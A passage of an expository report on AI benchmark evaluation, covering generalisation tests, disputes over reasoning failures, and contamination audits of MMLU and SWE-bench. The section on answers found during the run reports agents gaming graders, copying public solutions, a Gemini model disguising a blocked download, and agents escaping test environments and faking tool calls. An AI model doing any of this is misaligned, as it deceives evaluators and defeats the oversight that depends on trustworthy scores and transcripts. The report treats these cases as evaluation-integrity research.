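| PAWS (pairs that share most of their words) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B does no better than guessing on PAWS, although its MNLI results alone would suggest that it generalises well. Which model appears to generalise better also depends on the test, since OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and trails by 20 on PAWS. OPT also scored only 58.8% on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues, so it may have been judging sentences by the words they share.

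Scores on different tests might rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task overall. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured accuracy at many points during fine-tuning. For each out-of-distribution test *a*, they fitted a curve *f*ᵃ that predicts accuracy on that test from in-domain accuracy *s*ₜ at checkpoint *t*. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted accuracy,

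*e*ₜᵃ = *s*ₜᵃ − *f*ᵃ(*s*ₜ),

and the partial correlation between tests *a* and *b* is

ρ = corr(*e*ᵃ, *e*ᵇ).

Suppose at one checkpoint the curves predict 70% on test *a* and 60% on test *b*, but the model scores 74% and 57%. The residuals are +4 and −3 points. If residuals on the two tests usually have opposite signs, ρ is negative, and a model that does better than predicted on one test tends to do worse than predicted on the other.

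Boglioni and colleagues found that the same two tests could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and that the tests didn't agree more for larger models. But these correlations compare checkpoints of the same model, so they show whether two scores fluctuate together during training, not whether models that do well on one test also do well on another. When a model stays near chance, as OPT does on PAWS, the residuals are mostly noise. The plain scores in the table are therefore better evidence that one test can't represent the others, at least for this task and models of this size.

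### Failure in an artificial world

The argument from failure is that a model that fails outside its training distribution was never reasoning. This holds only if the test was solvable, nothing other than an inability to reason caused the failure, and a model that could reason would have passed.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, make this argument about chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. They trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They used two operations on the strings. The first, ROT13, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the second moves the first letter to the end. Applying them in that order turns APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN.

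The models got every answer right on combinations they had trained on. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained them on every pair of operations except two shifts in a row, then tested them on that pair. The models got 0.01% of the answers right, although the reasoning steps before the answer were always correct. The researchers think the models were following the most similar pattern they had seen. For example, shifting APPLE once gives PPLEA, and shifting it again should give PLEAP. But in training only ROT13 had followed a shift, and applying ROT13 to PPLEA would give CCYRN.

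The result shows that correct-looking steps don't guarantee that a model has learned each operation separately. But the training data also fitted a rule that ROT13 always follows a shift, so the models had no evidence that this rule was wrong. The models quickly learned the missing combination when it made up just 0.015% of the data in a later round of fine-tuning. This could mean that the fine-tuning only added one more pattern, or that the models had already learned most of what they needed.

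In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. He also argues that applying fixed operations is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon one that isn't working. Finally, he criticises the paper for lacking a human comparison, since people also reason worse outside their own field.

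A later version of the paper partly answers the first objection. It includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B that show similar trends. The Llama and Qwen models had broad training before the letter puzzles, but fine-tuning on a few patterns may have specialised them to those patterns. The experiments still don't test a model that tries several approaches and corrects itself.

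The paper also offers a mathematical bound:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a sampling term,

where *B* is the largest possible error on one item and Δ, between 0 and 1, is the distance between the training and test distributions. This is an upper limit on the error, so it can't show that the error actually grows with distance. If the two distributions have no inputs in common, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the largest error possible. A model could get everything right on such a test without contradicting the theorem.

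### Failure on puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with full-sized models, using puzzles whose rules stay the same as the size grows. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *N* disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small stacks, but their accuracy fell to near zero as the number of disks grew. They also wrote less reasoning as they neared that point, and giving them the solution method didn't help.

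Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blames the design of the tests. One of his objections, that the original study counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures, is plainly right. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. The puzzle has no solution with more than five pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these cases, but they point out that the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

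Lawsen's other main objection is that the models ran out of space or chose to stop listing moves. He estimates 10 tokens per move, so the 255 moves for eight disks would take 2,550 tokens, well below the 64,000-token limit, and he concedes that the collapse comes too early for the limit itself to explain. Stopping early can't explain illegal moves either, and with eight disks the first one came at around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a Tower of Hanoi test in which no answer was cut off by the 30,000-token budget, and also concludes that token limits were not the main constraint.

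Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both puzzles. Even when they asked for only a few moves at a time, the model began to fail at Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. With that boat, one pair can keep rowing back to fetch the next, so the solution is long but repetitive. The model struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, which takes far fewer moves but has few valid routes. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

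A model's score can also collapse without its reasoning collapsing. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it solves 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% with seven disks, 8% with eight and almost none with ten. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it should solve about 3% with nine disks, where Shojaee and colleagues report its collapse. A constant error rate wouldn't explain why models reduced their reasoning effort, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed only four valid moves in River Crossing. But for Tower of Hanoi, much of the apparent collapse could come from small errors accumulating.

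When Lawsen asked models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. The puzzle is so famous that they may have memorised the program, so this success is weak evidence of generalisation. It does show that a model can know the method and still fail to list every move. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the test is meant to measure whether a model can carry out the steps unaided. The failures are good evidence about that narrower ability.

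Later results suggest that the limits depend on the model. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro solves block-stacking puzzles, one of the types on which the 2025 models collapsed, and still does well when the puzzle is disguised. The model's reasoning grew in proportion to plan length instead of shrinking. However, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of models including GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, and argues that performance still collapses once solutions get long enough. Any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will have such a limit, including a person working without notes.

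### Rare programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tries to separate familiarity from problem-solving by keeping the problems the same and changing the programming language. Sharma and Chopra asked models to solve 80 problems in five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their values. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, listed 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 125 as Whitespace.

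The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the strange languages. In three of these, Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, most of GPT-5.4's failures were programs that wouldn't run because they broke the language's grammar. Knowing how to solve a problem doesn't help a model much if it can't write valid code in the language. The prompts included the documentation, so the failures show that the models couldn't learn the languages well enough from reading it once.

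Three months after GPT-5.4's release, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested it again as a coding agent. It could now edit files, run programs without limit and submit each solution up to three times. The table combines GPT-5.4's results from the two papers.

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck | Whitespace |
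|---|---|---|
| Write one program after reading the documentation | 2.5% | 0% |
| Try up to five times, with error messages | 6.2% | 0% |
| Work as an agent, but write Brainfuck directly | 36% | Not tested |
| Work as an agent and choose its own method | 98.8% | 100% |

The agent averaged 99.7% across four of the five languages. The EsoLang-Bench website had listed 13.8%, on Brainfuck, as the highest score in any one language, achieved by an earlier version of the same kind of agent. The model's score on Whitespace could have gone from 0% to 100% without any change to its weights, so the first result was weak evidence of what the model could achieve with practice and feedback.

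The agent most often wrote a Python program that produces the Brainfuck program, so it did most of the work in a language the model knows well. The 36% score is the relevant one for the claim that GPT-5.4 can write Brainfuck by hand, while the 98.8% score is relevant to the claim that it can deliver a working Brainfuck program, because that ability includes finding a way to use a language it knows.

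Rarity also can't be the only reason the languages are hard. Brainfuck has 16 times as many GitHub projects as Whitespace, but all six agents that Sharma and colleagues tested did better on Whitespace. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 81.3% on Whitespace and 5% on Brainfuck. Writing long programs in Brainfuck requires careful tracking of memory cells, which would be difficult even with plenty of examples.

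Weaker agents didn't improve much when the researchers described the successful strategy to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with or without the description, but 64 when it also had a small library of helper code that contained no solutions to the test problems. Sonnet seems to have lacked the tools to carry out the strategy rather than knowledge of it. Haiku solved only seven problems even with the library, so missing tools don't explain every failure.

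### Problems that nobody had solved

Testing a model on an open problem avoids much of the dispute about training data, because no copy of the answer exists. Scott Aaronson describes an example in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the construction in the proof is completely new.

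Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so that every condition in a list of three-part conditions holds. Trying every choice takes about 2^*n* steps, and according to the hypothesis, the time needed must always grow exponentially with *n*. Lean had checked OpenAI's proof, and other researchers posted simpler ones within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

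A model could not have recalled either result from its training data. Many published results had assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, so a model that repeated the literature would have been wrong. A proof checker also rules out the kind of shortcut that worked on the question-answering tests, because an argument that only resembles a proof won't pass. These results establish that AI systems can produce correct solutions that go beyond anything in their training data, which contradicts the strong claim that they can only reproduce patterns they have seen.

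The results are weaker evidence of generalisation across subjects. The training data would have contained the definitions, related theorems and many proof techniques, so the systems were finding new answers in a familiar subject. Developers can also check mathematical work automatically, which is much harder to do for a legal strategy or a medical diagnosis. Because companies choose which successes to announce, we can't use two famous solutions to estimate what share of open problems their systems can solve. First Proof's ten problems are better for that purpose, since the organisers fixed the list in advance.

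An impressive solution doesn't show that a system is reliable either. A system that solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts, and a proof checker will pick out the correct answer. Someone who asked once, without a checker, would have a 99% chance of getting a wrong answer. Even the best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, which came out a month after these proofs, made repeated mistakes on easy questions.

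### Broad coverage and the intended use

One response to this dispute is that broad training coverage is a legitimate route to ability. A doctor is more useful for having seen thousands of cases, and nobody excludes the familiar ones from her success rate. Chollet would answer that coverage gives a system skill without the capacity to acquire new skills, so it fails when the work changes. Both can be right, because a customer may need the skill today, while a forecaster wants to know how the system will perform on tasks that don't exist yet.

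On this view, generalisation can only be judged against a stated use. Suppose a model gets 98% of familiar requests right and 40% of unfamiliar ones. It gets about 95% right overall in a job where 5% of requests are unfamiliar, but 69% in a job where half are. Its ability to generalise is the same in both, but only the second job depends heavily on it. If a wrong answer to an unfamiliar request could cause serious harm, even 5% may be too many.

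The changes a test includes and the help it gives the model should also depend on the intended use. For example, a company with its own internal programming language needs to know how well a model writes code in a language that isn't on the public web. If its staff will run the model as an agent with an interpreter, a test that allows only one attempt from the documentation could lead the company to reject a model that would do the job. But if the model has to write code that can't be run first, the one-attempt score is the relevant one.

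## Combining the tests into a verdict

No single test from the earlier sections is enough to settle an audit. An auditor has to choose tests that cover the likely ways the model was exposed to the benchmark, then decide how much each result adds to the others.

| Test | Access needed | Route it can detect | Main false positive | Main false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | Training data | Direct | Stock phrases, source passages | Rewording, translation |
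| Search by meaning | Training data | Direct, distributional | A related text judged to be a duplicate | Duplicates outside the part searched |
| Canary string | Model's output | Direct | String learned from a page without test items | Copies without the string |
| Watermark or planted answer | Token predictions, or answers alone | Direct | Chance, at a rate the auditor can calculate | Marked items reworded or deleted |
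| Completion or masking probe | Model's output | Direct | Predictable wording | Recall weakened by later training |
| Order test | Token probabilities | Direct | Published order not arbitrary | Few copies, or shuffled ones |
| Membership or dataset inference | Token probabilities | Direct | Reference questions of a different kind | Signal too weak |
| Tracing sources | The documents behind the items | Derivative | A public source that the model never learned | A source nobody listed |
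| Comparing dates | Item dates and training cutoff | Temporal | An outcome published but not learned | A stated cutoff that omits post-training |
| Altered questions | Model's answers | Direct, distributional | Harder or unclear variants | Gains that carry over to the variants |
| New questions | Model's answers | Direct, temporal | A harder new test | Practice on the same pattern, which raises both scores |
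| Checking the run | Transcripts, files, network records | Acquired | A page with the question but no usable answer | Missing or altered records |

Only the comparisons with altered or new questions estimate how many points a model gained from exposure to the benchmark. Most of the other tests can show at best that exposure happened.

### From the claim to the verdict

The auditor should fix the settings and thresholds for every step before seeing any results.

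1. Write down the claim, and the smallest inflation that would change a decision based on it.
2. Check a sample of the benchmark's items for wrong answers and unfair scoring, especially items that the best models fail.
3. If the system could search the web or run code during the test, check the records of the run. The evaluator already has them, so this needs no help from the developer.
4. Search the training data if it is open. If it is closed, compare the dates of the items with the training cutoff and find out which items and answers are public.
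5. Probe the model for recall, with control questions it can't have seen.
6. Compare its score with its score on altered or new questions, and do the same for models that had no exposure.
7. If the claim is about a wider ability, test the model on related benchmarks too.

Suppose 5 points of inflation would change the decision. The estimates below are 95% intervals for the inflation, after subtracting the control models' drop.

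| Verdict | A result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Inflated | 6 to 12 points |
| Not shown to be inflated | −2 to 3 points |
| Sound for a narrower claim | −2 to 3 points on new questions of the same kind, but a poor score on related benchmarks |
| Unknown | −3 to 12 points, or no fair comparison |

The second verdict requires a test that could have detected 5 points of inflation. Without one, the verdict is "unknown", even if every probe was negative. It is also "unknown" if the auditor finds the questions in the training data but can't estimate their effect on the score.

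### Two tests that fail for the same reason

Bayes' rule shows how much each result should change the auditor's mind:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if exposed ÷ chance of the result if not exposed).

In an illustrative case, an auditor starts with a 20% probability that a model trained on the benchmark's questions, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A completion probe flags 60% of models that trained on the questions and 10% of those that didn't, so a flag multiplies the odds by 6, raising them to 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

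The auditor then hides words in the questions and asks the model to fill them in. This masking probe has the same error rates and also flags the model. Multiplying the odds by 6 again gives 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

That calculation is wrong if both probes are reacting to predictable wording. An unexposed model that can guess how a question ends can often guess a hidden word in it. Suppose that, among models the first probe has flagged, the second flags 90% of the exposed ones and 80% of the unexposed ones. The second flag multiplies the odds of exposure by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises them to 1.69. The probability of exposure is then 63%, not 90%.

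A comparison with new questions makes a better second test because it fails for a different reason than the probes do. If it shows an excess drop in 70% of exposed models and 10% of unexposed ones, regardless of what the probes found, then a drop multiplies the odds of exposure by 7 and raises the probability from 63% to 92%. The absence of a drop multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.9 and lowers the probability to 36%.

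The auditor can measure how far two probes overlap by running both on models and benchmarks where exposure is impossible and counting how often both give a false positive. The 92% is only the probability of exposure, and exposure may have added ten points to the score or none.

### An audit of MMLU whose methods seem to converge

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, the March 2026 audit of MMLU, combined three experiments on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B.

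| Experiment | Method | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Web overlap | Search the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject; flag a question if over 30% of its 8-word runs and its exact answer appear in the top five snippets | 13.8% flagged |
| Rewording | Have GPT-4o paraphrase 100 other questions, and also rewrite them so that they describe their subject without naming it | Average drop of 7.0 points on the indirect versions |
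| Masking | Hide a wrong option or a word of the question and ask the model to restore it | 72.5% flagged, averaged over the models |

The paper concludes that the three methods independently rank the subject areas in the same order of contamination, with science and mathematics first, then professional subjects, social sciences and humanities. Its own figures contradict this. The rewording experiment included no social science subject, and accuracy on the indirect versions fell least in the area ranked most contaminated. The average drop was 9 points in the three science and mathematics subjects, 11 in the two humanities subjects and 20 in law.

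The paper also describes law, computer science and ethics as among the most contaminated subjects in the web search. None of the six subjects in the rewording experiment is on the paper's list of the 15 most contaminated.

The other two experiments produce the same order, but the web search barely separates the last three areas, with 16 of 126 questions flagged in professional subjects, 12 of 99 in social sciences and 12 of 117 in humanities. The figures for single subjects are even less certain. Philosophy's 66.7% is six questions out of nine, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 88%. The two methods may also agree because standard textbook wording is easy to find online and easy to complete.

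The paper estimates that contamination raised scores by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the area, but this estimate adds no evidence that exposure helped. The paper multiplies accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4, which for science and mathematics gives 0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4 = 0.054, or 5.4 points. Because the 0.4 is fixed, the estimated gain would be the same even if exposure had helped no model. The paper cites ConTAM for this formula, but ConTAM subtracts a model's score on clean questions from its score on all questions.

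#### Scores that don't fit together

The average drop on indirect wording is 7.0 points in the table of models and 11.5 in the table of subjects. The average for indirect wording is 54.5% in both tables, but the average for the original wording is 61.5% in the table of models and 66.0% in the table of subjects.

The error seems to be in the original-wording scores of GPT-4o (58.8%) and GPT-4o-mini (52.9%). Every other score in the table of models corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 96. These two fit 10 and 9 correct answers out of 17, or 60 and 54 out of 102. If the table of subjects is right, the two models together answered 133 of 192 original questions correctly, or 69%.

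Correcting the total would also remove another oddity, which is that GPT-4o appears to improve by 8.9 points when the questions are paraphrased. That improvement is hard to explain by either memorisation or reasoning. With the corrected total, the two GPT models together would lose about 12 points on the paraphrases.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, where guessing would give 25%. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, scored 67.7% in the same experiment, and DeepSeek reported 90.8% for R1 on the whole of MMLU at release. R1 also restored none of the 513 hidden words, while the other models restored at least half. But it had the highest rate of partial matches for the hidden options, at 76.6%.

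The researchers call this "distributed memorization", meaning that R1 stored the content of MMLU without its wording. A fault in extracting R1's answers is more likely. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a program that takes the first letter it finds, or cuts the output short, would score it close to chance. Such a program would also find no exact matches, but a long passage of reasoning would contain many of the hidden option's words. Reading a few of the raw outputs would show which explanation is right.

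The 72.5% figure has no proper control. The researchers assumed that a model would almost never guess a hidden word, as if it drew words at random from its vocabulary. But any reader could restore the last "rolls" in the baker problem from earlier sections if it were hidden, because the word appears twice before. The models other than R1 restored 13% to 21% of the hidden wrong options exactly, which is better evidence of exposure, though some short options can also be guessed.

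The rewording experiment didn't test an unexposed model, so it couldn't measure how much harder the new versions were. Law had only about 16 questions, so three faulty rewrites could cause most of its 20-point drop.

There is still good evidence that some MMLU questions are online with their answers, and moderate evidence that most of these models have seen some of them. It is unknown how much their scores are inflated.

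### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

It audited the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

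- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a detail that the task never mentioned. One task, from the code checker Pylint, required a function called `get_annotation`, and a correct fix that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One task described a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

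*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts this at about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and a leading score of 80.9% would leave little room for improvement.

#### Evidence of recall in three companies' models

To look for evidence of memorisation, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, reference fix and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much to the model being tested.

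Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 was told that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and it replied with a new condition that also covered a missing password, which the hint had not mentioned. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, although the printed answer puts the new code a few lines too early.

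These examples are convincing for the tasks they cover. But OpenAI published only a handful, without a rate for each model, and it didn't question the models about similar fixes outside the benchmark. A model that knows Django's code well might recall those fixes just as easily.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the file that needed changing up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 53% of the time on projects outside it. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* and got a less certain answer. They matched each benchmark task with another bug fix from the same project and a similar date, then discarded pairs in which either description revealed the file, which left 100 pairs.

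GPT-4.1 included a correct file in its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the other tasks. The 95% interval for that gap runs from −3 to 23 points, so the researchers called the result inconclusive. They also tested whether models could reproduce the fixes themselves, but drew no conclusion from that test because their scoring program had failed its accuracy check. The fixes for the other tasks were public too, so even a gap of zero wouldn't have shown that the models hadn't seen the benchmark.

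#### Separating recall from faulty tests

Faulty tests lower a benchmark score and recall raises it, so the score alone can't show how large either effect is. OpenAI collected independent evidence of each. Engineers could judge whether a test was fair without knowing what any model remembered, and a model could recite a fix whether or not it would have passed the test.

Both effects apply to tasks that are almost impossible without inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these, including the Django task whose required parameter it recalled from the release notes. If it solved all 31 by recall, then recall added 6.2 points to its score. The true figure may be lower, because a model can sometimes guess a name like `get_annotation`. It may also be higher, because recall may have helped with tasks whose tests were fair.

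OpenAI's decision was sound, because a gain of a few points no longer had a clear meaning. Its statement that improvements "increasingly reflect" exposure goes further than its evidence, which includes no estimate of how much exposure contributed to the latest gains. The verdict on the claim that a model can fix about 80% of such bugs is "unknown", and the score could be too high or too low.

#### The replacement

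OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, because its probe had found fewer signs of recall there and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with human supervision had judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate team of engineers had judged 249 (34%) broken. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

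In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presented a corrected version of the benchmark. The researchers removed 89 tasks and repaired 391 of the other 642. When they changed an instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix had to solve the new version from its text alone. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the tasks. The researchers also examined 27 repaired instructions. Of these, 18 belonged to tasks that no system had solved before, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those. Flaws in the benchmark had therefore caused many of the earlier failures.

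This doesn't show that the models solved the tasks without recall. Dan and colleagues note that the projects and their fixes are older than the models, and that their protocol prevents copying during the test but not memorisation during training. Developers have also noticed signs of memorisation. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 mention it in notes to their SWE-Bench Pro scores. Ganhotra wants every score to come with an audit trail, and criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings without saying which tasks it had judged broken.

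### Answers found during the run

Seeing solutions during a test can change a model's score as much as seeing them in training. While preparing the new version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the model retried those tasks with GitHub blocked, it solved 237. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the benchmark, although the model might have failed some of them on a second attempt even with GitHub available.

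Blocking one website isolates the effect of leaked answers better than turning off web search entirely. In Wang and colleagues' study of medical questions, Tongyi Deep Research scored 87.3% on MedMCQA with web search and 72.5% without it, but that gap includes any gains from legitimate research as well as from leaked answers.

An auditor can check the files, the network and the transcripts.

The answer may be in the test environment. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents on SWE-bench Verified that searched a project's version history and found later code in which the bug was already fixed. Dan and colleagues deleted the version history from their tasks. They also grade each solution in a fresh copy of the environment, because an agent can tamper with the one it worked in. In the old set-up, a script got full marks without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with one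 that printed "PASSED".

Angulo and colleagues call that grader gaming and distinguish it from contamination, because it changes what the scorer does and gives the agent no information about the answer. Grader gaming calls for a better scorer rather than isolation, which is the remedy for a leaked answer.

In 32 of 642 runs with open network access, Claude Opus 5 contacted sites that host code, and in 25 it downloaded the project it was meant to repair. Dan and colleagues now allow connections only to the server that runs the model. A Gemini model once disguised a download request as traffic to that server, and the system refused it. Instructing an agent not to look for answers is no substitute for blocking access, because it relies on the agent being tested to comply.

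**Transcripts.** Wang and colleagues distinguish search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that also contain the answer. On one test, their detector for the last kind had no false positives but missed about one case in six. NIST's AI centre has too many transcripts for people to read, so it uses language models to review them. NIST says it gives each reviewer a list of the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and a category for anything else. Through these reviews, the centre found both leaked solutions and grader gaming in its own evaluations.

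A transcript is weaker evidence if the agent could have altered it. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents broke out of their test environment, and outside investigators estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they studied contained deliberately faked tool calls. So an evaluator also needs records collected outside the environment, such as a log of all traffic leaving it.

### A form for reporting what was checked

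Angulo and colleagues propose that every published score come with a four-field form. It covers the following:

- scores for separate groups of items, such as common and rare diseases
- the software around the model, its budget and the number of attempts
- the controls for each of the five routes of exposure
- whether others can generate fresh items by the same procedure

For each route, the evaluator writes "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The evaluator should give a reason for each "unknown": nobody outside the company could know, nobody checked, or the answer is confidential. For exposure during the run, "controlled" requires evidence about the files, the web and the boundary of the test environment, where applicable.

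A form for Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on the new SWE-Bench Pro might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Groups of items | All 642 tasks: 99.4%; 51 hard tasks, chosen partly by which ones models failed: 98.0% |
| Set-up | Claude Code, very high reasoning effort, 50 minutes per task |
| Direct | Not controlled: tasks and fixes are public and older than the model |
| Derivative | Not controlled: so are the projects' documentation and release notes |
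| Temporal | Not controlled: later versions of the code are public |
| Distributional | Unknown: not assessed |
| Acquired | Network locked, history deleted, transcripts scanned; "controlled" only with separate monitoring of the boundary |
| Fresh items | Fixed set of tasks; no generator |

The boundary rule is easy to overlook. In their own example, Angulo and colleagues mark exposure during the run as "controlled" but record no boundary monitoring. They point out that under their rule, that entry is "unknown".

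#### What 41 documents disclosed

Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents to see how much evaluators already report. The documents were 12 system cards (the reports companies publish with their models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 reports by third parties. For the first capability score in each document's main text, the coders recorded whether the document reported each item fully, partly or not at all. The rates below cover the 38 documents left after three exclusions.

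| Item | Fully reported | Reported at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for separate groups | 39% | 58% |
| Set-up and budget | 13% | 92% |
| Direct exposure | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative exposure | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal exposure | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional exposure | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired exposure (21 documents where it could occur) | 5% | 38% |
| Whether others can generate fresh items | 11% | 50% |

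No document addressed all five routes, and no system card fully reported any of the eight items. That may make companies look worse than they are, because the coders judged each system card by one of the dozens of tests it covers, while a benchmark paper can spend many pages on a single test.

The coders often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance),

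which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items. When one coder read five documents a second time, the two readings agreed with a kappa of 0.84.

Some of the low kappa values mean little. For derivative exposure, the coders gave the same code 79% of the time, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly every code was "not at all" and chance alone would produce that much agreement. Pooling all eight items raises kappa to 0.46 only because it lowers the agreement expected by chance from 69% to 55%. Observed agreement, which gives partial credit for near misses, is 76% with or without pooling, so the pooled kappa is (0.76 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or about 0.46.

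The coders really disagreed about exposure during the run. They gave the same code only 55% of the time, and 10 of the 18 disputes that remained after a clarification were about whether the agent had any way to find answers at all. Depending on how those disputes are settled, between 0% and 45% of documents fully report this route. The finding that no document covers all five routes is more secure, because no document fully reports derivative exposure, however the disputes are settled.

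The evaluator who fills in the form will know things that the coders had to infer, such as whether the network was on. But the form relies on the evaluator's honesty. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that it can make a missing control obvious but can't prevent a false entry.
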